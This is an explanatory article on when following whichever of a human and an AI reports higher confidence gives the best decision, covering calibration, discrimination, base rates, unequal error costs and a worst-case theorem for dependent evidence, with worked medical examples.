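# Choosing between a human decision and an AI decision by comparing their confidence

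## What is the higher-confidence rule, and what must it beat?

When two parties give different answers to the same question, the higher-confidence rule is to adopt the answer of the party that reports more confidence. Suppose a radiologist reads a scan as benign with 70% confidence, and an AI system classifies it as malignant with 85% confidence. Under the rule, the decision is "malignant". If both had answered "benign", that would be the decision regardless of their confidence, so the rule only matters in disagreement cases, where the human and the AI give different answers.

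Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, named the rule Maximum Confidence Slating and tested it on pairs of people. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, applied it to a person paired with an AI. When there are two options, their version follows the party whose probability is further from 0.5. The radiologist's 70% for "benign" is a 0.30 probability of malignancy, which is 0.20 away from 0.5. The AI's 0.85 is 0.35 away, so the rule selects the AI's answer.

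The higher-confidence rule requires both the human and the AI to judge every case, because it compares their confidence. This distinguishes it from most deferral policies, which are rules, usually fitted to past cases, for choosing whose answer to use in each case. A deferral policy can assign an easy scan to the AI so that the radiologist doesn't have to read it.

### Why the human has to answer first

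The radiologist should commit to both an answer and a confidence before seeing the AI's. Otherwise disagreements tend to disappear, including the useful ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. A wrong suggestion cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. When a reader who would have been right alone adopts the wrong suggestion, the reader and the AI agree on the mistake, so a rule for settling disagreements can't correct it.

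People can also move only part of the way towards an AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate, saw the AI's, and then estimated again. Their second estimates moved towards the AI's, and they gave their own first estimates only slightly more weight than the AI's.

Working with an AI can also shift people's confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes in three blocks of 40 tasks: alone, with an AI, and alone again. Their self-confidence moved towards the AI's in the second block and stayed there in the third. Telling them immediately whether each decision was right weakened the effect. So if people answer before seeing the AI's answer, it can't influence their own, but their confidence may still be affected by earlier work with the same AI. If their confidence shifts but their accuracy does not, comparing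 confidence becomes a less reliable way to choose between their decision and the AI's.

### Three ways to compare two confidences

The simplest version compares the confidence numbers as reported. It needs no past data, so it can run on the first day of a new system. But it assumes that 85% from the human means the same as 85% from the AI, and people differ in how they use a confidence scale.

Koriat removed such habits by rescaling every participant's confidence to a common mean and spread. This is equivalent to subtracting a party's average confidence from each of its reports and dividing by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far its reports typically fall from that average. Suppose the radiologist averages 65% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the AI averages 92% with a standard deviation of 5. Then the radiologist's 70% is half a standard deviation above her average,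 the AI's 85% is 1.4 standard deviations below its own, and the decision flips to "benign". This version requires a batch of earlier reports from each party, but it doesn't require knowing which answers were right.

It fails for a party whose confidence never varies, so Koriat had to drop a participant who reported 50% on every trial, along with the partner matched to her. It also loses information when one party is more confident for good reason. An AI that averages 92% because it is right 92% of the time is treated as equal to a much weaker partner. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, found a similar loss in pairs of people with very unequal ability and a benefit in well-matched pairs, though both effects were small.

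The third version does use right answers. Recalibration replaces each reported confidence with the accuracy observed at that level on past cases, and the calibrated comparison then applies the rule to those accuracies. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, did this for people and image classifiers. Participants had rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high, and the researchers replaced each rating with that person's average accuracy at that level. They sorted the classifier's scores into ten equal bins between 0 and 1 and replaced each score with the classifier's average accuracy in that bin. If the radiologist's past answers at around 70% confidence were right 78% of the time, and the AI's at around 85% were right 74% of the time, the rule again selects "benign".

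This requires graded cases for both parties at every confidence level. If 200 past cases are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds 20. An accuracy near 80% estimated from 20 cases has a standard error of about 9 points, more than twice the gap just used to decide the scan. Fewer, wider bins give steadier estimates but blur real differences in confidence.

All three versions need a rule for ties. Ties are common on coarse scales, such as the four confidence levels Nguyen and colleagues used. Language models can produce them even on a fine scale because they favour round numbers, a tendency that *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measures as the share of reports that are multiples of five. Bang and colleagues broke ties between raw scores at random, repeated the draw a hundred times and averaged the results; after normalising the scores, they had no ties. Li and Steyvers's procedure gives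 ties to the AI, using the human's answer only when the human's recalibrated confidence is higher. Where records show which party is more accurate overall, giving that party the ties is usually better than choosing at random.

### Calibration and discrimination

Recalibration corrects a party's calibration but not its discrimination. A party is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers it gives at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a party's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Here are three imaginary parties, each right on 70 of 100 questions.

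| Party | Confidence reported | Right at that level | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 99% on 50, 95% on 50 | 45 of 50, 25 of 50 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Calibrated | 90% on 50, 50% on 50 | 45 of 50, 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.74 |

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes how to calculate expected calibration error. The method sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The error is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The overconfident party's confidence is 9 points too high on half of its answers and 45 points too high on the other half, so its error is 27 points, or 0.27.

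AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that one of a party's right answers, chosen at random, has higher confidence than one of its wrong answers, also chosen at random, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The overconfident party's 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,125 pairs and ties in 850, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or 0.74. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so replacing 99% and 95% with 90% and 50% doesn't change it.

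The flat party follows an example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) that uses 60% throughout. The overconfident pattern occurs in real systems. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) classes five of the six language models in its appendix as "discriminative but miscalibrated". For scale, Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for language models on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

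When the rule compares raw scores, it follows the overconfident party in every disagreement with a partner who never goes above 90%. Recalibration fixes this by turning the second row of the table into the third, but it doesn't help the flat party, which has only one confidence level to relabel. Li and Steyvers similarly note that an AI model's calibration can often be corrected after the fact, while improving its discrimination generally means changing the model.

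Calibration also comes in degrees. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a way of grouping cases. In the weakest sense, all patients form one group, and a forecaster who gives every patient the population rate of a disease is calibrated. In the strongest sense, the forecast matches the true probability for each individual case. Expected calibration error groups answers only by their confidence, so confidence can be far too high or too low on particular kinds of case even when the score is good.

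Papers use "calibrated" loosely, which affects how their results should be read. Nguyen and colleagues call their AIs "well-calibrated" or "poorly-calibrated" according to AUROC, which measures discrimination, so their experiment varied discrimination.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

On a question with two options, a disagreement leaves exactly one party right. The accuracy of any method that leaves agreed answers alone is therefore:

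accuracy = share of cases both get right + (share of disagreements × chance of picking the right party)

Suppose a human and an AI decide the same 100 cases. Both are right on 60, both are wrong on 10, only the human is right on 12, and only the AI is right on 18. The human is right on 72 cases in total and the AI on 78, so the AI is the better party, meaning the one with higher overall accuracy.

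Always following the AI picks the right party in 18 of the 30 disagreements, so the rule has to pick correctly in more than 18 to be worth having. A coin flip would average 15 correct picks, giving 75 correct decisions in total, which is more than the human alone and fewer than the AI alone. The rule would total 81 with 21 correct picks and 90 with all 30. No method of choosing between the two answers can exceed 90, because both are wrong on the other 10 cases.

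The rule could reach 21 by siding with the human 13 times, 8 of them correctly, and with the AI 17 times, 13 of them correctly. Compared with following the AI throughout, it gains 8 cases and loses 5. More generally, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that when the AI is more accurate than the human and agreed answers are kept, the combination beats both parties if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final answer sides with the human against it. Combined accuracy above that of the better party is called complementarity.

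Their counts from a study of knee MRI scans show people falling short of this condition. Twelve radiologists gave a reading, saw the output of a simulated AI, and then made the final decision themselves rather than by a rule. The radiologist and the AI disagreed in 507 of 1,548 readings, and the AI was right in 284 of those, or 56%. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of the disagreements but were right in only 202 of them. Their final decisions were right 77% of the time, compared with 80% if they had always followed the AI.

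The number of correct picks the rule needs depends on how much more often one party is right than the other when they disagree. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares committees of three people with an AI of similar accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI is far more accurate than the human majority vote on 952 test questions. The share of correct picks in the table counts only cases where exactly one party is right, so it still applies if some questions have more than two options.

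| Data | Human accuracy | AI accuracy | Correct picks needed to beat the AI | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100-case example | 72% | 78% | over 60% | 90% |
| Knee MRI, Campagner and colleagues | 76% | 80% | over 56% | 95% |
| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | 62.5% | 65.3% | over 55% | 78.0% |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 49.9% | 68.9% | over 76% | 77.8% |

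The last two rows have nearly the same ceiling but differ in how accurate the confidence signal must be to help. A signal slightly better than chance produces some gain when the parties are evenly matched. When the AI is 19 points ahead, the rule must choose correctly more than three times in four to avoid scoring below the AI alone, and perfect choices would add only 9 points.

### The better party as the baseline

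Many studies test whether people do better with an AI than without one. That test is easy to pass when the AI is the stronger party, since letting it make every decision would pass too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better party. The experiments cover many tasks and many ways of working together, so this figure doesn't measure how well the higher-confidence rule works. It does show that a combination can beat humans alone and still do worse than following whichever party is better.

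That policy also needs data, because somebody must know which party is better. In the 100-case example, the two accuracies differ by six percentage points, and it would take about 330 graded cases for a gap of that size to be two standard errors from zero. With fewer graded cases, an organisation could easily pick the wrong party to follow, and with none it would be guessing. The raw version of the rule can run in either situation, but nobody could yet check whether it was helping.

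## When is following the more confident party the best possible choice?

The higher-confidence rule gets at least as many cases right as any other way of using the two reports if all of the following conditions hold. The question has two options, equally likely before anyone examines the case, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Both parties are calibrated. Their evidence is independent given the truth, so among scans that really are malignant, knowing the radiologist's report doesn't help to predict the AI's, and the same goes for benign scans.

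### Adding up the evidence

The proof is easiest to follow using odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4, and 20% gives odds of 1/4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has +1.39, 20% has −1.39 and 99% has +4.60. The sign shows which option is more likely, and the distance from zero grows with confidence.

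By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence occurs with malignant scans than with benign ones. If half of all scans are malignant, the starting odds are 1, so the odds a calibrated party reports are simply the likelihood ratio of its own evidence. When the two parties' evidence is independent given the truth, their ratios multiply. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds:

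combined log-odds = human's log-odds + AI's log-odds

The radiologist is 70% confident that a scan is benign, and the AI is 85% confident that it is malignant. Her log-odds of malignancy are −0.85 and the AI's are +1.73, which add up to about +0.9, or a 71% chance of malignancy. Whenever the two disagree, one number is positive and the other negative, so the sum has the same sign as the number farther from zero, which is the more confident party's. When they agree, both numbers have the same sign and the agreed answer stands. Following the more confident party therefore always selects the more likely option.

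The AI's answer has a 71% chance of being right here, although the AI is calibrated and reported 85% confidence. Calibration means the AI is right in 85% of all the cases where it reports that figure, including those where the radiologist agrees.

Other ways of merging the two reports lead to the same decision. A plain average gives a 57.5% chance of malignancy, and averaging the log-odds gives 61%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend multiplying probabilities when people hold private information and taking a geometric average, which here means averaging the log-odds, when they share it. When the two options are equally likely at the outset and the two possible errors are equally bad, all of these formulas give the more confident party's answer, so the decision doesn't depend on which one is right.

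### Where the gain comes from

Suppose the radiologist reports 90% confidence on half of the scans and 60% on the rest, while the AI reports 80% on half and 70% on the rest. Each is right 75% of the time overall. If their confidence levels are unrelated, each of the four combinations occurs in a quarter of cases, and the higher confidence in the four combinations is 90%, 90%, 80% and 70%. Following the more confident party is then right 82.5% of the time, the average of those four figures.

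Choosing by confidence can beat always following the more accurate party only if confidence varies from case to case. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) derived the best decision rule for any number of independent judges who each vote for one of two options without reporting their confidence. The rule weights each vote by the log-odds of that judge's overall accuracy and adds one term for the prior odds and one for unequal payoffs. The sign of the total determines the choice. With two judges and both extra terms at zero, the heavier vote always wins, so the best policy is to follow the more accurate judge every time.

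For the same reason, a less accurate AI can be more useful than a more accurate one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) derives a formula for the accuracy of a calibrated person who always has the same confidence and switches to the AI whenever the AI is more likely to be right. For a person who is right 70% of the time, the formula gives a combined accuracy of 81% with an AI that has 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85, but 79% with an AI that has 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.70.

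Confidence also has to mean the same thing for both parties. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) models two people deciding which of two brief displays contained a faint target. Each person's confidence is the strength of their signal relative to their own noise. The pair adds the two scores, which in a disagreement means following the more confident person. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities (how sharply their answers respond to the target), the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. It would be √(s₁² + s₂²) if they could instead pool their full signals, weighted by reliability.

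For two people who each have a sensitivity of 1, following the more confident person and full pooling both give a joint sensitivity of 1.41. For sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, full pooling gives 1.04, but following confidence gives 0.92, which is worse than the better observer alone. Following confidence does worse than the better observer whenever the weaker one has less than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. This happens because a poor observer's noise sometimes produces a signal that is strong by her own standards, and the model gives it as much weight as an equally strong signal from a good observer. Calibration would reduce her confidence to match how often such signals are right. If the target were equally strong on every trial, comparing calibrated confidence would give the same sensitivity as full pooling.

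### When one option is more common

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. The human estimates a 70% chance that a patient has it, and the AI estimates 20%. The AI is more confident because its estimate is further from 50%, so following the more confident party leads to a decision of "healthy". But both estimates are above 10%, so both parties found evidence of disease.

The starting odds are 1/9. The human's odds of 7/3 are 21 times higher, and the AI's odds of 1/4 are 2.25 times higher. Applying both ratios to the starting odds gives 1/9 × 21 × 2.25 = 5.25, an 84% chance of disease. The same calculation in log-odds is:

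combined log-odds = human's log-odds + AI's log-odds − prior log-odds

With these numbers, the combined log-odds of disease are 0.85 − 1.39 + 2.20 = 1.66. Each party's estimate already includes the base rate, so adding the two counts it twice, and the last term removes one copy. With the human at 0.7, the AI would have to put the probability of disease below about 4.5% for the combined estimate to favor no disease.

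Agreement can mislead in the same way. If both parties give a 0.4 probability of disease, both answer "healthy". Their odds of 2/3 are each six times the starting odds of 1/9, so the combined odds are 1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4, an 80% chance of disease. No method of choosing between their answers can reach "disease", because neither party gave that answer. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this synergy: two opinions together justify a higher probability than either person held. Their simplest formula treats 0.5 as the neutral point and would turn two estimates of 0.4 into 0.31. At 10% prevalence the neutral point is 0.1, so the same two estimates count in favour of disease.

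The correction depends on whether the reports include the base rate. A person who neglects it, or an AI trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, may report a 0.7 that would be justified only if half of all patients were sick. If neither the 0.7 nor the 0.2 includes the base rate, the combined odds are 7/3 × 1/4 × 1/9, which is a 6% chance of disease, compared with 84% if both include it. When parties give only yes-or-no answers, the rule for combining them has to account for the base rate. Campagner and colleagues note that requiring both parties to say "disease" may beat following the human alone when prevalence is low, because it reduces false alarms. When prevalence is high, accepting a "disease" answer from either may beat following the AI alone.

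Recalibration on local cases can show how often answers at each confidence level are right, but it has to be done separately for each answer. Suppose that when a party is 80% confident, its "healthy" answers are right 90% of the time and its "disease" answers are right 40% of the time. If four in five of these answers are "healthy", the overall accuracy is exactly 80%. The party would then look well calibrated in a check that pools both answers, even though most of its "disease" answers are wrong.

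### When there are more than two options

When there are three possible diagnoses, a party's confidence in its first choice does not show how it ranks the other two. Here, each diagnosis is equally likely at the start, and the parties' evidence is independent given the correct diagnosis.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| AI's probability | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
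| Product | 0.025 | 0.2025 | 0.025 |
| Combined probability | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The human answers A and the AI answers C, with equal confidence. The rule's answer has a 10% chance of being right, whichever way it breaks the tie. The best answer is B, which both parties rated nearly as likely as their first choice, but the rule can't select it because neither party gave it.

The rule can also choose the wrong one of the two answers. Suppose the human assigns probabilities of 0.55 to A, 0.40 to B and 0.05 to C, while the AI assigns 0.10 to A, 0.50 to B and 0.40 to C. The rule selects A because the human is more confident, but the combined probabilities are 20% for A and 73% for B. The human only slightly prefers A to B, whereas the AI considers B five times as likely as A. Choosing between the two answers requires comparing how strongly each party prefers its own answer to the other's,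 and confidence determines that preference exactly only when there are two options.

People rarely supply the numbers this requires. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) consider it impractical to ask a person for a probability on every label, so in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* they collected one answer with a confidence rating of low, medium or high. Suppose the human in the table's example reports only "A, 50%", and we split the remaining half equally between B and C. The calculation then favours C at 48% over B at 43%, and the strong case for B is lost.

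Past cases can recover some of this information. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers counted how often people gave each label for each true category, then used those frequencies to update the AI's calibrated probabilities. If people often say A when the truth is B, an answer of A raises the probability of B as well. In one of their examples, a person labels a noisy picture of a bear as a dog, and the AI gives "bear" a calibrated probability of 0.78. The combination keeps "bear" at 0.74 and moves some probability to "dog". Across two image sets, the method made fewer errors than either party alone:

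| Image set | Human error | AI error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, 10 categories | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H, 16 categories | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

These gains come from a method that weighs every label and can return one that neither party chose, so they don't show how well the higher-confidence rule would do on the same images.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

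The less confident party's answer can be the better choice when one error is more harmful than the other. Suppose again that the two options are equally likely, but a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. The radiologist says "malignant" with 60% confidence and the AI says "benign" with 80%. The combined odds of malignancy are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, or a 27% probability, so the rule's answer of "benign" is probably correct. But if a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 for treating the scan as benign and 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 for treating it as malignant.

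Treating the scan as malignant has the lower expected loss when the probability of malignancy is above 1/11, or about 9%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold for a yes-or-no investment, where the decision-maker invests if the combined probability of success is greater than the cost, regardless of which party is more confident.

When one kind of error is more harmful than the other, the best decision can also differ from one both parties agree on. If both choose "benign" with 70% confidence, the combined chance of malignancy is 16%, still above the threshold for treating the scan as malignant. The decision can then depend on the formula for combining the reports. Estimates of 10% and 20% average 15%, which is high enough to treat the scan as malignant, but combining them as independent evidence gives less than 3%, which is too low. At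 a threshold of 50%, both formulas would lead to "benign".

Nitzan and Paroush give the example of a criminal jury, where convicting an innocent person may be worse than acquitting a guilty one. In their formula, unequal harms and unequal priors can cancel out. If 10% of patients have a disease and missing it is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the decision depends only on the two likelihood ratios. In that case, when the human's evidence and the AI's evidence favor different answers, the decision should go to the party whose estimate is further from 10% in log-odds, regardless of how far it is from 50%.

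### Which tasks come close

A laboratory task like the one Bahrami and colleagues modelled can meet most of the conditions by design. There are two answers, the experimenter can make them equally common, and neither mistake is worse than the other. Small departures from these conditions do little harm. If 40% of patients have a disease, the prior term is only 0.41, so it changes the choice only when the two parties' confidence is close. For example, the human might put the probability of disease at 0.70 and the AI at 0.25. The AI is more confident, so the rule gives "healthy", while the full calculation puts the probability of disease at 54%. Following the rule here lowers the chance of being correct by 8 percentage points.

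Screening for a rare cancer is much further from the conditions under which following the more confident party is best, because the disease is uncommon and a missed case is far worse than a false alarm. If both parties report calibrated probabilities, the prevalence and the relative harm of a missed case and a false alarm are enough to correct the calculation. But the corrected calculation is no longer the higher-confidence rule, because it can overrule the more confident party or even both parties at once. Diagnosis among many diseases requires either a probability for each disease from both parties or enough past cases to learn what each party's answers imply.

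Independence is harder to judge from a description of the task. It is most plausible when the parties have different information, as when a doctor has known a patient for years and an AI has learned from population records. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with simulated humans and Kerrigan and colleagues' method on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images. When the simulated human saw only age, sex and the lesion's location, the combination was most accurate with the best-calibrated version of the image classifier, as the theory predicts. When the simulated human used the same image model as the AI, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated version, because the method was counting the same evidence twice.

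Most human-AI pairs in image tasks look at the same picture, so their evidence overlaps. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlation between the underlying scores that two parties give to the same label. It was around 0.4 for a person and an image classifier, and around 0.7 for two people. A person and an AI are therefore closer to independence than two people are, at least on those images, but still some way from it. Kerrigan and colleagues also found fairly weak dependence in their two image sets, and point out that a method that assumes independence can still choose the best answer when the assumption is false. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) observe in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that nothing generally guarantees that a human's and an algorithm's estimates are independent, so weak dependence can't be taken for granted in a new task.

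## Why can the rule do worse than both parties, even when both are calibrated?

The higher-confidence rule can be less accurate than either the human or the AI alone when their evidence isn't independent. Suppose a radiologist examines scans of 35 patients, an AI analyzes the same patients' blood tests, and each reports the probability that a patient has a certain disease.

| Group | Patients | Radiologist's probability | AI's probability | Patients with the disease |
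|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20 |
| D | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |

Both the radiologist and the AI are calibrated. The radiologist reports 0.8 for the 25 patients in groups A and C, and 20 of them (80%) have the disease. She reports 0.3 for the 10 patients in groups B and D, and 3 of them (30%) have it. The AI reports 0.8 for groups B and C and 0.3 for groups A and D, and the counts are the same. Each party is right about 20 of the 25 patients it calls diseased and 7 of the 10 it calls healthy, for a total of 27.

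The rule is right about only 22 patients. In groups A and B it always adopts "disease", because 0.8 is further from 0.5 than 0.3 is, and all 10 of those patients are healthy. It is right about all 20 patients in group C and 2 of the 5 in group D. Other ways of merging the reports make the same mistakes. For a patient in group A or B, averaging the two probabilities gives a 55% chance of disease, and adding the log-odds gives 63%.

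This could happen if the common form of the disease always shows up in both tests. An abnormal result in only one test would then be a false alarm, however convincing it looked by itself. The three sick patients in group D would have a rarer form that neither test detects.

Someone with records of how such cases turned out could do much better. They would see that patients with one high and one low report are healthy, and that most patients with two low reports are sick. By deciding on that basis, they would get 33 of the 35 right, including three patients whom both parties called healthy.

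### Identical reports can call for opposite decisions

Now suppose that every report stays the same but different patients are sick: 3 in group A, 3 in group B, 17 in group C and none in group D. Both parties are still calibrated, and each still judges 27 patients correctly, but this time following the more confident party works.

| Method | Right in the first version | Right in the second version |
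|---|---|---|
| Always follow the radiologist, or always the AI | 27 | 27 |
| Follow the more confident party | 22 | 28 |
| Follow the less confident party | 32 | 26 |

The reports are identical in the two versions, so no method based only on the reports can distinguish them. Following the more confident party does worse than both parties in the first version, as does following the less confident party in the second.

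Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is general, and call the result a "No Free Lunch" theorem. It covers any fixed method that turns the parties' calibrated probabilities into an answer to a two-option question. Unless the method in effect always follows the same party, it is less accurate than the least accurate party on some set of cases. The higher-confidence rule, averaging and majority voting can all fail in this way.

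### How the proof works

The proof constructs the bad cases. If a method doesn't always follow the AI, there must be some pair of reports for which it overrules the AI. The higher-confidence rule does so when the radiologist reports 0.8 and the AI 0.3. Applied to those numbers, the construction needs 38 patients:

- Seven are healthy. The radiologist reports 0.8 for them and the AI reports 0.3.
- Another 28 are sick. The radiologist can't distinguish them from the seven healthy patients, so she reports 0.8 for them too. The AI is certain that they are sick.
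- The last three are also sick. The AI can't distinguish them from the seven healthy patients, so it reports 0.3. The radiologist is certain that they are sick.

Both parties are calibrated, since 28 of the 35 patients the radiologist gives 0.8 are sick, as are 3 of the 10 the AI gives 0.3. The rule and the radiologist both answer "disease" for the seven healthy patients, so each gets 31 of the 38 patients right. The AI misses only the three sick patients it gives 0.3, so it gets 35 right.

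So far the rule has done worse than the AI and no better than the radiologist. Swapping the two parties' roles produces another 38 patients on whom the rule does worse than the radiologist and no better than the AI. Over all 76 patients, each party gets 66 right and the rule gets 62.

The same construction works for other methods and other probabilities if the group sizes are adjusted to keep both parties calibrated. It needs only one pair of reports for which the method overrules the radiologist and another for which it overrules the AI. It doesn't work for a method that always follows the same party, because that method never overrules that party. Peng and colleagues handle reports of exactly 0.5 in a separate step.

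### What calibration leaves out

Peng and colleagues explain that this can happen because confidence can be calibrated overall without being calibrated once the other party's answer is known. In the first version of the 35-patient example, the radiologist reports a confidence of 0.8 for 25 patients. She is right about all 20 on whom the AI agrees with her and wrong about all 5 on whom it disagrees, so she is right 80% of the time overall. But the rule uses confidence only to settle disagreements, and in those cases she is always wrong when she reports 0.8.

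How badly the rule can do depends on how often the parties disagree. A calibrated party is wrong in 20% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. If the other party disagrees in 20% of those cases or fewer, the confident party could be wrong in every disagreement. If the other party disagrees in half of them, the confident party can be wrong in at most 40% of the disagreements, so it must be right in at least 60%. An organization that knows a party is calibrated can work out this minimum from how often the two disagree, without knowing who was right each time.

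Complete certainty is an exception, because a calibrated party that reports a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right in those cases, whatever the other party thinks. So it is safe to follow one party by default and switch to the other only when the other is certain. Peng and colleagues suggest that either the human or the AI could catch the other's obvious errors this way. Confidence of 95% isn't enough, because the two might disagree only in the 5% of cases where the confident party is wrong. Certainty is also hard to establish from past records, since even a party with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right.

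### What the theorem does not show

The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that each method does badly on at least one set of cases, but it doesn't show how often such sets occur in practice. An organization can't conclude that the rule will do badly on its own cases, only that calibration alone doesn't prevent this.

The theorem also applies only to methods that always give the same answer to the same reports. Settling each disagreement with a coin flip has an expected accuracy equal to the mean of the two parties' accuracies, which is never below the worse party's. In the first version of the example, coin flips would get 27 answers right on average, five more than the rule.

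The result also depends on how success is measured. Peng and colleagues note that if the goal is a probability with low squared error, averaging the two reports never does worse than the worse party. In the example, averaging reduces the total squared error from 6.1 for either party to about 5.5, even though acting on the averages produces five more wrong decisions. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two options.

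A similar worst-case result holds when the parties don't report confidence. In *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, Pan, Chen and Kong (2023) study ways to combine yes-or-no recommendations from two experts. They compare each method's accuracy with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees both experts' evidence and knows how it relates to the truth. If that relationship could be anything, no method can guarantee a shortfall from the ideal of less than 50 percentage points, and always following the first expert guarantees a shortfall of at most 50. If the experts' evidence is independent given the truth, choosing at random when they disagree guarantees a shortfall of at most 25 points.

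Independence is one of two conditions that Peng and colleagues identify behind successful ways of combining predictions. The other is learning from past cases how the parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth, as the records made possible in the 35-patient example. They are more hopeful about learning, because nothing guarantees independence.

### When both parties rely on the same evidence

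Dependence often arises because the human and the AI use some of the same evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this for questions with two equally likely answers. Each party sees some of the available clues and reports calibrated log-odds. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human also has.

One kind of decision-maker in their model ignores the overlap and simply adds the two log-odds. That amounts to following the more confident party, so their formula for this person's accuracy also applies to the higher-confidence rule. If τ measures how informative a party's evidence is, the party's accuracy alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With τ_H for the human and τ_A for the AI, the rule's accuracy is Φ(r), where

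r = (τ_H + τ_A) / √(2(τ_H + τ_A + 2λτ_A))

The term with λ is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice. The middle column below shows the formula's results for a human who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time. The last column shows the best accuracy possible with the same two reports if the overlap were known.

| Share of the AI's evidence the human already has | Higher-confidence rule | Best use of the two reports |
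|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| 40% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| 60% | 79.4% | 80.1% |

Most of the decline would happen under any method, because two parties with the same evidence have less information between them than two parties with different evidence. The rule itself loses less than one point in every row. Still, the rule does worse than always following the AI once the overlap passes about 53%.

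When the human is more accurate than the AI, the rule can be less accurate than she is only if the overlap is more than half. For numerical estimates, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds a threshold of one half, below which using the AI always reduces the human's expected error, even if she ignores the overlap.

In Kong and colleagues' model, the rule never does worse than both parties, and the formula implies that it never trails the better party by more than about 1.4 percentage points. The rule did much worse in the 35-patient example, where it scored 63% and each party scored 77%. The results differ because in the model, stronger evidence for an answer never makes that answer less likely, whatever the other party reports. In the example, a high report from one party and a low one from the other was a sign that the patient was healthy. To find out whether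 it faces the serious problem or the mild one, an organization can check how often the more confident party has been right in past disagreements.

A more capable AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with the human. Kong and colleagues show that if an AI's clues are a random sample of all those relevant to a question, the human is expected to have the same share of the AI's clues as of all relevant clues, however many the AI collects. To reduce the overlap, the AI has to look for clues the human is likely to lack.

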